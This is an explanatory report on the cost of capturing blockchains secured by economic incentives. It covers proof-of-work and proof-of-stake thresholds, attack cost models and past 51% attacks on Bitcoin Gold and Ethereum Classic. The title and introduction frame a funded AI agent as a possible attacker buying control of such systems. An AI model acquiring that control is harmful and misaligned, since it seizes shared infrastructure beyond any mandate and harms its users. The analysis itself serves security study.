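# What it would cost a well-funded AI agent to capture systems secured by economic incentives

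## How economic incentives protect a shared system, and what capture means

Economically secured infrastructure is a shared computer system that relies on rewards and penalties for the people who run it, rather than on a trusted operator, to work correctly. The main examples are public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend, one batch of transactions (a block) at a time. Anyone can take part and earn coins for doing the work honestly, while cheating should lose them money.

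Capture means gaining enough weight in such a system to decide what it records, whether for a short time or a long one. Since anyone may join, anyone with money can try to buy that weight, and the software applies the same rules to a company, a government or an AI agent with a funded account. The cost of capture depends on how these systems reach agreement.

### One record among strangers

A digital coin, unlike a banknote, can be spent twice, because its owner can sign it over to one person and then to someone else. A signature alone does not prevent this double-spending, because it proves that the owner agreed to a payment but not that the payment came first. The usual remedy is a bank or mint that sees every payment and rejects the second one. In *Bitcoin* (2008), the pseudonymous Nakamoto objected that the whole money system then depends on the company running the mint, and proposed publishing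 every transaction and having the participants agree among themselves on a single order.

Computer scientists call this kind of agreement consensus, and they had long known how to reach it in a closed group. A firm that knows its database is on ten servers can work out how many may fail before the copies start to disagree. Consensus is harder in an open system because, as Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) point out in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, nobody knows who the participants are or how many there are, they come and go as they please, and one participant may pose as many by using different names.

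A simple vote doesn't work because one person can pose as a crowd. Nakamoto noted that if every internet address had one vote, anyone able to collect addresses could win. So votes have to depend on something that costs money to accumulate, such as computing power or coins. Splitting these among a thousand names doesn't increase the total. This keeps fake identities from adding votes, but it also means that voting power can be bought.

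### Proof of work

Bitcoin ties weight to hashpower, the computing power that participants called miners use to add blocks. Each miner gathers new transactions into a block and then searches for a number that, when combined with the block and put through a standard scrambling calculation (a hash function), gives a binary result starting with a required number of zeros. Miners can find this number only by trial and error. Each extra zero required doubles the average work, but checking an answer still takes a single calculation. The miner who finds an answer broadcasts the block and collects newly created coins plus any transaction fees. The other miners check that the transactions are valid and that the coins haven't already been spent. They accept the block by starting work on the next one, which includes the previous block's hash. The software adjusts the difficulty so that blocks arrive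 at a steady average rate.

A lone miner may wait a very long time for a reward, so many miners join a mining pool, which combines its members' hashpower and shares the income. The pool's operator often chooses what goes into the blocks, which can give a few operators a lot of practical influence even when many people own the machines.

Since each block contains the hash of its predecessor, changing an old block means redoing its work and the work of every block after it. Sometimes two miners finish a block at nearly the same moment and the chain splits. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) explains that participants then follow the branch with the most work in it. The blocks on the losing branch drop out of the record. Replacing recently accepted blocks with a competing version is called a reorganisation. Small reorganisations happen by accident, but an attacker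 tries to cause one on purpose.

Nakamoto calculated the probability that an attacker who is *z* blocks behind ever catches up. If *p* is the chance that an honest miner finds the next block and *q* is the chance that the attacker does, the probability is (*q*/*p*)^*z* when *q* is smaller than *p*, and 1 otherwise. An attacker with a quarter of the hashpower and six blocks to make up has a probability of (1/3)^6, or about one in 730. A fuller calculation includes the progress an attacker may have made in secret while the recipient of a payment waited. To push the risk of reversal below 0.1%, the recipient should wait for 5 further blocks against an attacker with 10% of the hashpower, 24 against one with 30%, and 340 against one with 45%. At ten minutes a block, 340 blocks take more than two days. No wait is long enough against an attacker with half or more of the hashpower, so the usual threshold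 for proof of work is one half, and many writers call a majority attack a "51% attack".

### Proof of stake

Ethereum worked on the same principle until September 2022, when it switched to proof of stake. Participants, called validators, now get their weight from coins they lock up, called their stake. According to ethereum.org's *Frequently Asked Questions*, joining takes a deposit of 32 ether, Ethereum's coin. For each time slot, the software picks one validator more or less at random to propose a block, and other validators vote on what they see, with votes weighted by stake. If the chain splits, participants follow the branch with the most stake behind it.

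Votes of this kind cost almost nothing to cast, so a validator could sign votes for two branches and collect a reward whichever one won, whereas a miner would have to divide the machines between them. Slashing deters this by automatically destroying some or all of a validator's stake after provable misbehaviour. *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017), which laid the basis for Ethereum's present system, reduced the list of offences to two, both of which involve a validator contradicting its own earlier votes. Because votes are signed, anyone can prove an offence by submitting two incompatible ones. In the 2017 design the offender lost the whole deposit, but in Ethereum today the loss grows with the number of validators slashed together, so each member of a colluding group loses more than a lone offender would.

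Buterin and Griffith also added finality, a point after which a block is a permanent part of the record. Bitcoin has no such point, and its payments only become less likely to be reversed over time. Under Casper, validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. A checkpoint becomes final once validators with at least two thirds of the stake have backed the chain containing it in two successive rounds.

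Two conflicting checkpoints would each need two thirds of the votes, and two groups of that size must overlap by at least one third of the whole (2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3). Everyone in the overlap has voted for both checkpoints and left evidence of it. So two conflicting histories cannot both become final unless validators with at least a third of all stake commit a slashable offence. But Budish and colleagues show that whether those validators are penalised before they sell their stake depends on how reliable the network is.

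*SoK*, a survey of the field by Saraswat and Nag (2025), describes a theorem by Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden that no protocol can both keep confirming transactions however many participants leave and guarantee finality through a network failure, because the remaining participants can't tell a long outage from a mass departure. Bitcoin keeps confirming transactions in either case and gives up finality. Ethereum combines a chain that keeps growing with a slower layer of votes that finalizes it about 15 minutes later. The October 2026 draft described in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Draft Seeks Faster Finality With Separate Consensus Mechanisms* (2026) is meant to shorten this delay but is still only a proposal.

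### What each share of the weight allows

Proof of stake has more finely graded thresholds than proof of work. The proof-of-stake rows below follow ethereum.org's guide, *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*.

| Share in the attacker's hands | What it allows |
|---|---|
| More than half of hashpower | Reversing recent payments and keeping chosen transactions out, for as long as the majority lasts |
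| One third of stake | Stopping new blocks from becoming final |
| Slightly more than one third of stake | Making two conflicting histories final, if network delays also divide the honest validators, and at the cost of the attacker's whole stake |
| More than half of stake | Choosing which branch the others follow, and so short reorganisations and censorship |
| Two thirds of stake | Making any valid history final without help, and replacing blocks that were already final |

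A third of the stake is thus enough to obstruct the system but not to control it. Ethereum's software counters obstruction by slowly draining the deposits of validators who fail to vote with the rest, until the others again hold two thirds of the stake and the obstruction ends.

These fractions are design choices and they vary. Most proof-of-stake chains assume that less than a third of the stake is hostile, but zkSecurity's *Optimistic One-Vote-Round Finality in BFT Consensus* describes newer protocols that save a round of voting by lowering this limit to 20%. EconoTimes' *Solana Validators Adopt Anza’s Alpenglow Upgrade Targeting 150-Millisecond Finality* (2026) reported that the validators of Solana, a large blockchain network, switched to one of these protocols, Alpenglow, on October 21, 2026. Its developer, the software company Anza, says it tolerates 20% hostile stake plus another 20%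 that has stopped responding. In exchange, blocks become final in about 150 milliseconds instead of 12.8 seconds, according to Solana. The share needed for capture therefore depends on the protocol and the kind of harm.

### Three grades of capture

A *brief reorganisation* is the mildest grade. The attacker holds a majority just long enough to replace the last few blocks, usually to double-spend. Moroz and colleagues use the example of an exchange that pays out dollars for coins and is left with neither when the reorganisation removes the coin payment from the record. Everybody else may notice little, and the attacker does not need to hold anything afterwards.

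An attacker can carry out *sustained censorship* for as long as it holds a majority. It leaves certain transactions, or certain people's transactions, out of every block and overrides any block that includes them. This moves nobody's coins, but it harms people who cannot pay, withdraw or top up a loan in time. Slashing helps little because it punishes validators for contradicting themselves, and a validator can ignore a transaction without doing so. Ethereum's users would have to agree among themselves to penalise the censors.

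With *lasting control*, the attacker decides the record indefinitely. In proof of work, the attacker must keep a majority of hashpower month after month. In proof of stake, an attacker with two thirds of the stake controls the past record as well as the future one, and the honest minority cannot vote the attacker out. The remaining defence is outside the software, where people can abandon the captured version and carry on from an earlier point without the attacker's coins. According to the Ethereum guide, this would be messy because honest payments made since the split could disappear, and some users will have profited from the captured version and will fight to keep it.

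Even an attacker with lasting control of every machine or coin in the system cannot forge a signature, create coins outside the rules, or spend coins whose keys are safe. Each participant's software checks every transaction and rejects an invalid one, however much work or stake supports it. Nakamoto noted one exception. Some users run lighter software that checks only the proof of work and relies on miners for the rest, and an attacker can fool these users with invented transactions for as long as it holds a majority.

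### What else rests on the same protection

Payment chains are the simplest case, but a good deal has been built on top of them, and some of it is more exposed.

Bridges carry value between blockchains, commonly by locking coins on one chain and issuing a claim to them on another. If a reorganisation erases the deposit after the bridge has issued the claim, the claim is worthless. Jump Crypto's *Bridging and Finality* (2023) describes the trade-off bridge designers face, in which waiting longer lowers the risk of reversal but makes the bridge less convenient. Some bridges also have their own group of validators, which an attacker could capture too.

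A program on a blockchain cannot look up the price of gold or the result of an election, so an oracle has to report it. Some price and event oracles settle disputes by a vote of people who have staked tokens, and the programs that rely on them pay out according to whichever answer wins. In token-governed organisations, members vote, in proportion to the tokens they hold, on how to spend a common treasury or change the organisation's rules.

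The limits on capture offer much less protection in these last cases, where a vote controls the coins. A signature check stops an attacker from spending coins controlled by someone else's key, but it doesn't stop a majority from voting to send itself the treasury. The majority doesn't have to forge anything, and the software will carry out its decision like any other.

### Costly, not impossible

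Budish and colleagues distinguish two things people may mean when they call a blockchain "secure". One is a mathematical guarantee that the record stays consistent and keeps growing as long as an attacker holds less than a stated share of the hashpower or stake. The other is a belief that no attacker will get more than that share and use it. A firm with ten servers can estimate the corresponding risk, that too many of them will fail, from failure rates because servers break by accident. Attackers act deliberately, so the belief needs an economic argument about what an attack would cost them.

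Economic incentives are meant to protect a shared system by making capture cost more than it yields. According to Moroz and colleagues, a payment is safe from a profit-seeking attacker if the net cost of reversing it exceeds the payment's value. For example, if a hypothetical chain costs $2 million to capture for an hour and an attacker could steal at most $500,000 in that time, the attack would lose money. If a customer starts sending $5 million payments over the chain, it becomes worth attacking even though its miners haven't changed. Signatures are different because forging one gets no easier when the coins behind the key rise in value.

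In Nakamoto's version of the argument, a "greedy attacker" with more computing power than all the honest participants together should find it more profitable to mine by the rules and collect the new coins than to wreck the system that holds their own wealth. That is plausible for someone who wants coins. The argument applies much less to an attacker with an outside motive, meaning a reason to capture the system that does not depend on earning money within it, such as a bet on a falling price or a wish to see the system stop. Such an attacker must be able to afford the capture but does not have to profit from it.

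## The cost of capture: renting against owning, and gross against net

Nakamoto's greedy attacker weighs what it could steal against what the attack would cost. That cost depends on whether the attacker rents its machines or buys them, and on how much of its spending it gets back. The gross cost of capture is everything the attacker must spend, and the net cost is that amount minus mining rewards, the proceeds of resold assets and profits made elsewhere. Economists also separate a flow cost, which the attacker pays only while the attack lasts, from a stock cost, which is the loss of a lasting asset such as machines or stake. Much of the published work builds on a short argument in *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024), which Budish, a University of Chicago economist, first circulated in 2018.

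### Why the price of security grows with the value protected

Budish begins with the honest miners. Let *N* be the number of units of hashpower they run, *c* the cost of running one unit for one block period (electricity plus the rental value of the machine), and *R* the dollar value of the reward for one block, counting both new coins and fees. Anyone may start mining. While the miners together spend less than the reward, mining makes a profit and more people join. When they spend more than the reward, some of them switch off. The numbers settle where

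*N* × *c* = *R*

An attacker from outside has to bring more hashpower than all the honest miners have. Suppose it brings *A* × *N* units, with *A* greater than 1, and runs them for *t* block periods. Its gross cost is then *A* × *t* × *N* × *c*. If *V* is the value of everything the attacker gains, the attack loses money when

*A* × *t* × *N* × *c* > *V*

Since *N* × *c* equals *R*, the two conditions combine into

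*R* > *V* / (*A* × *t*)

Users have to fund *R* for every block as long as the network runs, while an attacker needs to win *V* only once. The divisor, *A* × *t*, depends on how long an attack takes and doesn't grow with the network. So if the prize becomes a thousand times larger, the recurring payment must too. Budish credits Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, with making the point informally in a 2016 blog post, which put the costs of attack and defence at a ratio of one to one.

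Budish compares proof of work to a bank with no police or courts behind it, which must keep enough guards at the door to outnumber any gang that might turn up. Most security doesn't work this way. An ordinary bank pays for a few guards and also relies on police who cover many banks and on courts that deter would-be robbers with the threat of prison.

A smaller *A* means a larger *t*, because an attacker with a bare majority gains on the honest miners slowly and has to keep paying for longer. Budish calculated the length and cost of an attack in which the attacker spreads its payments over six blocks and the recipients wait for six more. With 51% of the combined hashpower, the attack takes about 57 block periods on average and costs 59 times *R*. With 60%, it takes about 13 periods and costs 20 times *R*, which is close to the minimum. The phrase "51% attack" may therefore have made attacks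 look slower and more expensive than they are.

At the cheapest setting, the reward for each block has to be at least 5% of what an attacker could gain. Longer waits lower this figure to 0.57% if the payments and the wait together cover 144 blocks, but a wait that long makes the network much less convenient.

Fitting more payments into each block would spread the cost of the same reward over more users. Budish considers this one of the more promising replies to the argument, but an attacker may also have more to steal on a busier network.

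### A worked example

Tarn is an invented proof-of-work network that produces 10,000 blocks a year, or one about every 53 minutes. Each block pays $10,000. Running one mining machine for one block period costs $10, $7 for electricity and $3 for interest and wear. With free entry, miners run 1,000 machines.

An attacker brings in another 1,500 machines and runs them for 20 block periods. If it rents them at $10 per period, its gross cost is 1,500 × $10 × 20 = $300,000, or 30 block rewards. Tarn's miners collect $100 million a year, which deters only attackers who would gain less than $300,000. If trading firms start using Tarn and an attacker could then steal $3 million, the block reward has to rise to $100,000 and the yearly bill to $1 billion.

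Buying the machines takes far more money up front than renting them, but the net cost can be the same. Suppose each machine costs $100,000, so 1,500 of them cost $150 million. If the attacker can sell them at the going price after the attack, it loses only $90,000 in interest and wear and $210,000 in electricity, a total of $300,000, the same as renting. Owning costs more than renting only if the machines lose their value. But an attacker that can't raise $150 million can't buy them, even if they would hold their value.

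### Subtracting what the attacker earns

The attacker also keeps the mining rewards for its blocks once its branch replaces the honest one as the official record. On Tarn, 1,500 machines produce 1.5 blocks per period, or 30 blocks over the attack, which earn $300,000. These rewards reduce the net cost of the attack to zero, even before the attacker steals anything.

Budish proves that the net cost of an attack is exactly zero if the attacker mines as cheaply as everyone else, the difficulty of mining doesn't change before the attack ends, and the price of the coin doesn't fall. Free entry makes the reward just large enough to cover the cost of mining, and the software pays it to whoever mined the winning blocks, even an attacker.

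Budish calls the frictionless case unrealistic and uses it as a benchmark. On Tarn, an attacker whose costs are 10% higher than in that case spends $330,000. If the coin's price also drops by 20%, the rewards bring in only $240,000, so the net cost is $90,000. The attacker also loses a fifth of the value of any double-spent coins it still holds.

The table shows how much depends on the coin's price. It leaves out whatever the attacker steals.

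| How the attacker gets 1,500 machines | What happens to the coin | Spent | Recovered | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents them | Keeps its value | $300,000 | $300,000 in rewards | $0 |
| Rents them | Becomes worthless | $300,000 | Nothing | $300,000 |
| Buys them | Keeps its value | $150.3 million, including interest and wear | $150 million from resale and $300,000 in rewards | $0 |
| Buys them | Becomes worthless, and so do the machines | $150.3 million, including interest and wear | Nothing | $150.3 million |

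*"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) shows that the net cost of an attack can be negative for an attacker who already mines on the network, because of the extra income from transaction fees.

Suppose that $9,000 of Tarn's block reward is new coins and $1,000 is fees, and that a miner with 600 of the 1,000 machines starts ignoring everyone else's blocks. Its machines cost the same as before and still produce 0.6 blocks per period. But the other 400 machines' blocks no longer count, so the record grows more slowly while payments keep arriving at the old rate. A queue builds up, and the attacker can fill its blocks with the payments that offer the highest fees. If fees rise to $1,200 a block, the attacker earns an extra $200 on each of the 12 blocks it mines in 20 periods, for a profit of $2,400 without any double-spending.

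A miner with less than half of the hashpower can sometimes do the same. Gans and Halaburda prove that a miner whose share exceeds some threshold below one half profits from bringing in enough outside machines to reach a majority.

The result depends on several conditions. Blocks must already be full, because fees don't rise when there is spare room and no queue. The coin's price must not react. Equally efficient miners must not rush to support the honest branch, even though its rising fees also make it more attractive to mine. In an earlier draft of the paper, Gans and Halaburda found that if such miners joined at once, the attacker would need as much hashpower as a complete outsider and would again face a positive net cost. If they joined late or had higher costs, the attack could still be profitable.

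For an attacker with no machines on the network beforehand, however, the net cost is above zero. Its extra hashpower adds blocks to the record faster, which shortens the queue of transactions and lowers the fees. The attacker can limit this loss to the shortfall in fees on a single block by stopping as soon as it is one block ahead.

Gans and Halaburda give two reasons to take the small sums in these examples seriously. First, an attacker who isn't double-spending doesn't rob an exchange that would then raise the alarm, and it can attack in short bursts. Second, small miners lose income each time an attacker discards their blocks, and as they leave, fewer miners control the remaining hashpower. The earlier draft extends the argument to proof-of-stake chains that follow the longest branch, but not to the voting designs that are now more common. The title of the later journal version, *"Zero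 Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Proof of Work Blockchains*, mentions only proof of work.

If mining costs alone don't deter attackers, something outside the protocol must. One candidate is retaliation. In response to Budish's early draft, Moroz and colleagues showed that a victim able to gather hashpower could fight to restore the original branch, which turns the attack into a war of attrition. Budish accepts the logic but objects that every large user would have to be ready to launch a majority attack at a moment's notice. The other candidate, which Budish discusses at greater length, is the fall in the coin's price.

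### When the machines lose their value

Budish thinks collapse, meaning a lasting fall in a system's value after an attack, may explain why the largest networks have held up so far. Two things have to be true for it to protect them. The mining hardware must be useless for anything else, as with chips that can calculate only one hash function, and the attack must destroy the hardware's value. Then the attacker loses a stock as well as paying a flow. If *C* is the price of a machine, the condition for deterrence is roughly

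*N* × *C* > *V*

On Tarn, an outsider needs at least 1,000 machines to match the honest miners, so it puts at least $100 million at risk. A miner who already owns half of the network's machines risks $50 million. The $10,000 block reward that deterred thefts of up to $300,000 now deters an outsider from thefts of up to $100 million, more than 300 times as much.

A partial fall in the coin's price can make a machine worthless. Suppose the price falls by 15% for good. A machine on Tarn then earns $8.50 per period instead of $10 and still uses $7 of electricity, which leaves $1.50 to pay for the machine instead of $3. The machine's price should fall by half, and a lasting 30% drop in the coin would reduce it to zero. A validator's staked coins, by contrast, lose value only in proportion to the coin's price, unless the validator also loses some to penalties.

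This protection has drawbacks. Tarn's honest miners would lose machines worth $100 million, and people who hold the coin would lose their savings. Anyone who gains from a collapse would have a reason to cause one. The protection also does not deter an attacker who rents, because the loss then falls on the machines' owners. The incident record should show whether attackers can rent enough specialised machines.

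This protection may not work a second time. After an attack, users could agree to switch to a new hash function, which would make the chips of both the attacker and the honest miners useless. Until someone built new specialised hardware, people would mine on general-purpose machines, and an attack would again have only a flow cost. Budish, following Buterin, concludes that the same attacker could strike repeatedly.

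Defenders who have already paid for their machines are also less likely to leave. *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) described a "death spiral" in which a falling price drives miners away, the network becomes cheaper to attack, confidence drops and the price falls further. *Why fixed costs matter for proof-of-work based cryptocurrencies* (Garratt and van Oordt, 2020) found that hashpower on specialised hardware responds less to a price fall than hashpower on other machines.

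For example, if Tarn's coin falls by 20%, each block pays $8,000. Miners who rent machines at $10 per period would cut back to 800. Miners who own their machines have already paid for them, so they only compare the $8 each machine earns with the $7 it uses in electricity. All 1,000 machines keep running, and an attacker still has to exceed their combined computing power.

Garratt and van Oordt take this as a reason to doubt the gloomier predictions for Bitcoin and other coins whose block rewards are shrinking. But they found that the protection is limited when the same machines can mine another coin, because their owners can switch when one coin's price falls. They conclude that it disappears altogether for a small coin whose price moves independently of the others'. Small networks that share hardware with large ones are therefore more vulnerable, because their defenders can leave and their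 attackers, whose machines would also keep their value, have less to lose.

### Machines that earn money elsewhere

A newer kind of network would use proof of useful work, in which the mining calculation that secures the blockchain also produces something customers will pay for, such as the output of an AI model. One worry is that these customers' payments would fund an attack.

The computer scientist Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, argues that competition removes this advantage. Let *e* be the cost of running a machine for one block period, *w* its income from useful work, and *M* the number of machines on the network. Each machine also earns its share of the block reward, *R*/*M*. Free entry means that the two incomes together just cover the cost:

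*w* + *R*/*M* = *e*

So a machine that earns only *w* loses *R*/*M*. Pass measures an attack by the cost of supplying half the network's hashpower for one block period, and assumes the attacker can't cash in its mining rewards, perhaps because the coin has crashed. The attacker then loses *M*/2 × *R*/*M*, or *R*/2, whatever the useful work is worth. Pass's full model allows for the extra computing needed to do both jobs at once, and gives the same answer.

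If Tarn's machines could each earn $6 per period from AI work, miners would need only $4 each from the block reward, and the same $10,000 would support 2,500 machines instead of 1,000. Half of the hashpower would then be 1,250 machines losing $4 each, or $5,000 per period, the same total as for 500 machines losing $10 each on the original Tarn. Kroll and colleagues likewise argued in 2013 that income from a by-product would draw in more mining until miners wasted as much as before.

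The cost of an attack depends heavily on the assumption about rewards. An attacker that can cash half of its rewards pays half as much as one that can cash none, and an attacker that can cash them all pays nothing, as in ordinary proof of work. Pass also assumes that an attacker can sell its useful work as readily as anybody else. This may be hard for an attacker with no customers, but difficulty selling would raise its costs.

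Pass's result covers only the flow cost. Useful work may reduce the stock cost, because the graphics chips (GPUs) that run AI models would still be worth money if the network collapsed. Where only some of the available GPUs mine, an attacker could also redirect others that already run AI models instead of buying more.

Pass discusses these problems and gives some counterarguments. A crash would wipe out the value of the coins that miners hold, which may be worth more than their hardware. If block rewards had been subsidising AI work, demand for GPUs would fall as well. Someone could also fill a warehouse with single-purpose mining chips without anyone noticing, whereas hoarding GPUs is harder to hide and means giving up the income they could earn. The algebra is easy to check, but it settles only part of the question, and Pass leaves a formal treatment of these stock effects to later work.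 Pass wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs, and a Pearl Network built on this kind of scheme already exists.

### What the attacker stands to gain

All of these conditions compare a cost with *V*, which is much harder to estimate. The usual example is double-spending. Kroll and colleagues doubted that it could pay for a majority attack, since people would stop accepting the coin once they feared that their payments might vanish. They also argued that the attacker would have to outspend the whole network for as long as the attack lasted, but this is a gross cost, so the argument is weaker if mining rewards cover most of it.

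Budish expects an attacker to make the largest payments the network can handle, spread over many accounts and blocks, so the possible gain grows as honest people use the network for larger sums. In one example, Budish supposes that an attacker can double-spend as much as honest users normally send in six blocks. To deter this attack, the reward for each block has to be 30% of the value of the honest payments in it if recipients wait six blocks, or about 3.3% if they wait 144. Budish compares the lower figure to the cost of a credit card payment.

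An attacker can also bet against the coin, then attack it to make its price collapse. In a short sale, a trader borrows coins, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. Futures contracts allow a similar bet. On Tarn, someone who rents 1,500 machines and destroys the coin has a net cost of $300,000, because the mining rewards become worthless. A short position of $1 million would cover that cost more than three times over. Someone who had to buy the machines would need a position of more than $150 million to cover theirs.

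In 2013, Kroll and colleagues thought it impossible to build a short position in Bitcoin large enough to justify an attack. That judgment now looks outdated, because Budish reported that the value of outstanding Bitcoin futures grew about a hundredfold between 2018 and 2024. A trader would still have to find people to take the other side of the bet, and might have to defend the profit in court.

Kroll and colleagues called an attack with an outside motive a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive to raise the value of his own. Their examples of attackers were a government that wants to stop illegal trade, a protest movement that wants to make a political point, and an investor who has bet on a lower price. They considered governments the most likely attackers and doubted that a protest movement could raise enough money.

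They modelled the threat as a two-player game. The currency's users value it at *B* and choose what mining reward, *R*, to pay. An attacker who values the currency's destruction at *G* then decides whether to spend slightly more than *R* to destroy it. If *G* is less than *B*, the users can save the currency by setting the reward equal to *G*. The payment works like a tax that lasts as long as the threat does. If *G* is greater than *B*, saving the currency would cost the users more than it is worth to them, so the attacker destroys it.

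The users usually won't know *G*. Suppose they value their currency at $100 million and believe that *G* could be anything from zero to $200 million, with every value equally likely. A larger reward improves the currency's chances but leaves the users with less if it survives. Their best choice is a reward of $50 million, which gives the currency only a one in four chance of surviving. Kroll and colleagues add that an attacker might not need to attack, because a believable threat could persuade people that the currency isn't worth defending and set off the death spiral for free.

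The game treats *G* as a sum of money even when the motive is political. That is reasonable for a trader, whose profit anyone could work out from the size of the bet, but much less so for an attacker who wants to keep a certain transaction from ever appearing or to stop the system. Neither aim has a market price, so a network's designers cannot look up the figure and set the block reward above it. One could define *V* as the most the attacker would be willing to spend, but for a determined attacker that may be everything it has. In that case the inequality cannot be used to predict whether the attacker will be deterred, because a financial loss would not give it a reason to hold back.

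An attacker with $1 million that it was willing to lose could rent a majority of Tarn's hashpower for about 66 block periods, or roughly two and a half days. If the coin kept its value, mining rewards would return some of the money and the attack could last longer. If the machines could only be bought, the attacker would need another $149 million.

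## Rented and recruited mining power: what the incidents show

Since 2018 attackers have captured several small proof-of-work coins, most famously Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic, often with rented hashpower. In 2025 a project called Qubic targeted a larger coin, Monero, by offering its miners better pay. These cases provide real figures for the flow cost of capture and show what the attackers gained.

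### Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic

Bitcoin Gold split off from Bitcoin in 2017. Ethereum Classic is the branch of Ethereum that kept the original record after a 2016 split. The attackers double-spent coins, and exchanges bore most of the losses, as Fortune (2018) described for Bitcoin Gold.

The figures below for double-spends known by February 2020 come from a list by Moroz and colleagues. Those for August 2020 come from Forkast's *Rented hash power for 51% attacks is a ‘huge vulnerability’*.

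| Coin and date | Attacks | Reported gain | Reported victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 16–19, 2018 | Number unknown | $17.5 million | Bittrex, an exchange |
| Ethereum Classic, January 5–8, 2019 | 12 | $1.1 million | Bitrue, an exchange |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 23–24, 2020 | 2 | $70,000 | Unknown |
| Bitcoin Gold, February 8–11, 2020 | 8, some of them apparent counterattacks | $120,000 | Unknown |
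| Ethereum Classic, August 2020 | 3 | Over $7 million from the first two | Exchanges, according to the news site The Defiant |

During the 2018 attack, Bitcoin Gold's communications director advised exchanges to wait for more blocks before trusting a deposit. A week later the developers proposed a new hash function, hoping to shut out anyone who had gathered hashpower for the old one. They made the change, but attackers returned in January 2020 with two reorganisations of about 15 blocks each. These were deep enough to defeat the rule at Binance, a large exchange, which had required 12 blocks before a withdrawal and then raised the number to 20.

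After the 2020 attacks on Ethereum Classic, ETC Labs, a company that supports the coin, planned to work with miners to keep hashpower steady, to watch for sudden jumps in hashpower and eventually to change the mining algorithm. The coin's developers also introduced MESS, a rule that makes it harder for a late-arriving branch of the blockchain to replace the existing one. *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, a paper by Badertscher, Lu and Zikas presented at the CRYPTO 2021 cryptography conference, cites a report that MESS might not give robust protection.

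Nobody has seen the attackers' financial records, so the published costs are estimates based on rental prices. In 2020 Forkast quoted about $3,800 for an hour of majority control over Ethereum Classic's mining power, compared with $513,000 for Bitcoin's. Badertscher and colleagues cited an estimate of a few hundred dollars an hour for Bitcoin Gold in early 2021. Such estimates can be too low because they leave out the rise in rental prices when somebody suddenly wants a lot of hashpower, or too high because they leave out the mining rewards that a successful attacker keeps. Moroz and colleagues call the website behind many of these estimates well known but sometimes unreliable. The margin of error hardly matters for Ethereum Classic, because the $7 million stolen in August 2020 would have paid for more than 1,800 hours at the quoted price.

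Double-spends on two other small coins in 2019 stole only about $10 and $30. Moroz and colleagues see this as evidence that attacks can be very cheap, since someone bothered to carry them out for so little. The attacks could also have been trial runs for something bigger.

A coin's price didn't reliably fall after an attack, although many models assume it does. Bitcoin Gold's price fell after the 2018 attack but rose after the one in January 2020. Litecoin Cash's price stayed fairly stable after six double-spends in July 2019. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of an attack from everything else that moves a price, but they make it hard to count on the prospect of a price collapse to deter attacks on a small coin.

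The list of attacks is probably incomplete. Many of its entries come from the Reorg Tracker, a system that monitored 20 coins from July 2019 to February 2020 and found 18 double-spends on four of them. Nobody monitored coins as closely before then, and an exchange that has lost money may prefer to keep quiet. Terry Culver, the head of ETC Labs, told Forkast that other blockchains were attacked more regularly and with less publicity, though Culver had an interest in presenting the problem as universal. Failed attempts are even harder to count, because an attacker whose secret branch never gets ahead has no reason to publish it.

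Deep reorganisations don't always involve a bought or rented majority, so a count of such attacks can also be too high. On April 25, 2026, Litecoin replaced 13 blocks. According to Litecoin's postmortem, an attacker had exploited a software bug to create an invalid block. Miners running older software accepted it and built on it, while a related fault stalled many of the miners who had upgraded. The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026) reported that the invalid branch took more than three hours to produce. By the time the upgraded miners had coordinated and overtaken that branch, the swap service NEAR Intents had paid out about 7.8 bitcoin for 11,000 litecoin that no longer existed. The head of a company connected with the service estimated the exposure at around $600,000.

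For NEAR Intents this was much like a double-spend, but the attacker needed one bad block and a bug instead of a majority of the mining power. The cost of capture is therefore the most an attacker would have to pay to reverse payments, and a software fault can make the actual cost far lower.

### Why a shared algorithm exposes the smaller coin

Miners can move their machines between coins that share a hash function, and a small coin's reward supports only a few of those machines. The rest mine larger coins, where an attacker can try to hire them. Moroz and colleagues calculated in February 2020 that one of the larger Bitcoin pools, with about 16% of Bitcoin's hashpower, had more than three times the entire hashpower of a smaller coin that used the same hash function.

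The rental market shows the same difference. NiceHash, a Slovenian marketplace where owners rent out hashpower, then offered the equivalent of about 0.5% of Bitcoin's total hashpower and 2% of Ethereum's. For one small coin, it regularly offered 70 times the coin's total. An attacker therefore could not have rented a majority of Bitcoin's specialised machines on that market, even at the quoted hourly price.

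Moroz and colleagues put the two main sources of friction into a formula. Let *R* be the block reward, *e* the number of blocks the attacker has to produce, *κ* the proportion by which its demand drives up the rental price, and *Δ* the proportion by which the coin's price falls afterwards. The attacker spends (1 + *κ*) × *e* × *R* and gets back (1 − *Δ*) × *e* × *R* in rewards, so

net cost = (*κ* + *Δ*) × *e* × *R*

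The formula gives the same $90,000 for the earlier attack on Tarn, with 30 blocks, 10% higher costs and a 20% fall in the coin's price. If *κ* and *Δ* are both close to zero, the cost of the attack is too. On the largest networks *κ* is enormous because the machines aren't for rent.

Owners of mining machines have some reason to turn an attacker away, since a crash would make their machines less valuable. But one refusal makes little difference if other owners accept, and Culver described the rental market as totally anonymous. NiceHash answered that it does not support majority attacks and can't be responsible for the security of every blockchain, any more than an internet provider can guarantee that all its traffic is harmless. It conceded that an attacker might abuse its hashpower. A lawyer for ETC Labs argued that rental services should check who their customers are, as exchanges do.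 Such checks would make it harder to rent hashpower anonymously, without changing the blockchain's software.

Moroz and colleagues knew of no double-spend carried out with a majority of hashpower against Bitcoin or Ethereum from 2015 to early 2020, even though both carried many payments large enough to tempt a thief. There may have been too few machines for rent, or thieves may have been deterred because people who send each other very large sums often know each other and could go to court. Perhaps nobody with enough money had yet wanted to attack. Any of these would explain the absence of attacks, so it is weak evidence about how a large network would fare against a rich attacker with an outside motive. It is also weak because large coins grew large partly by avoiding such attacks.

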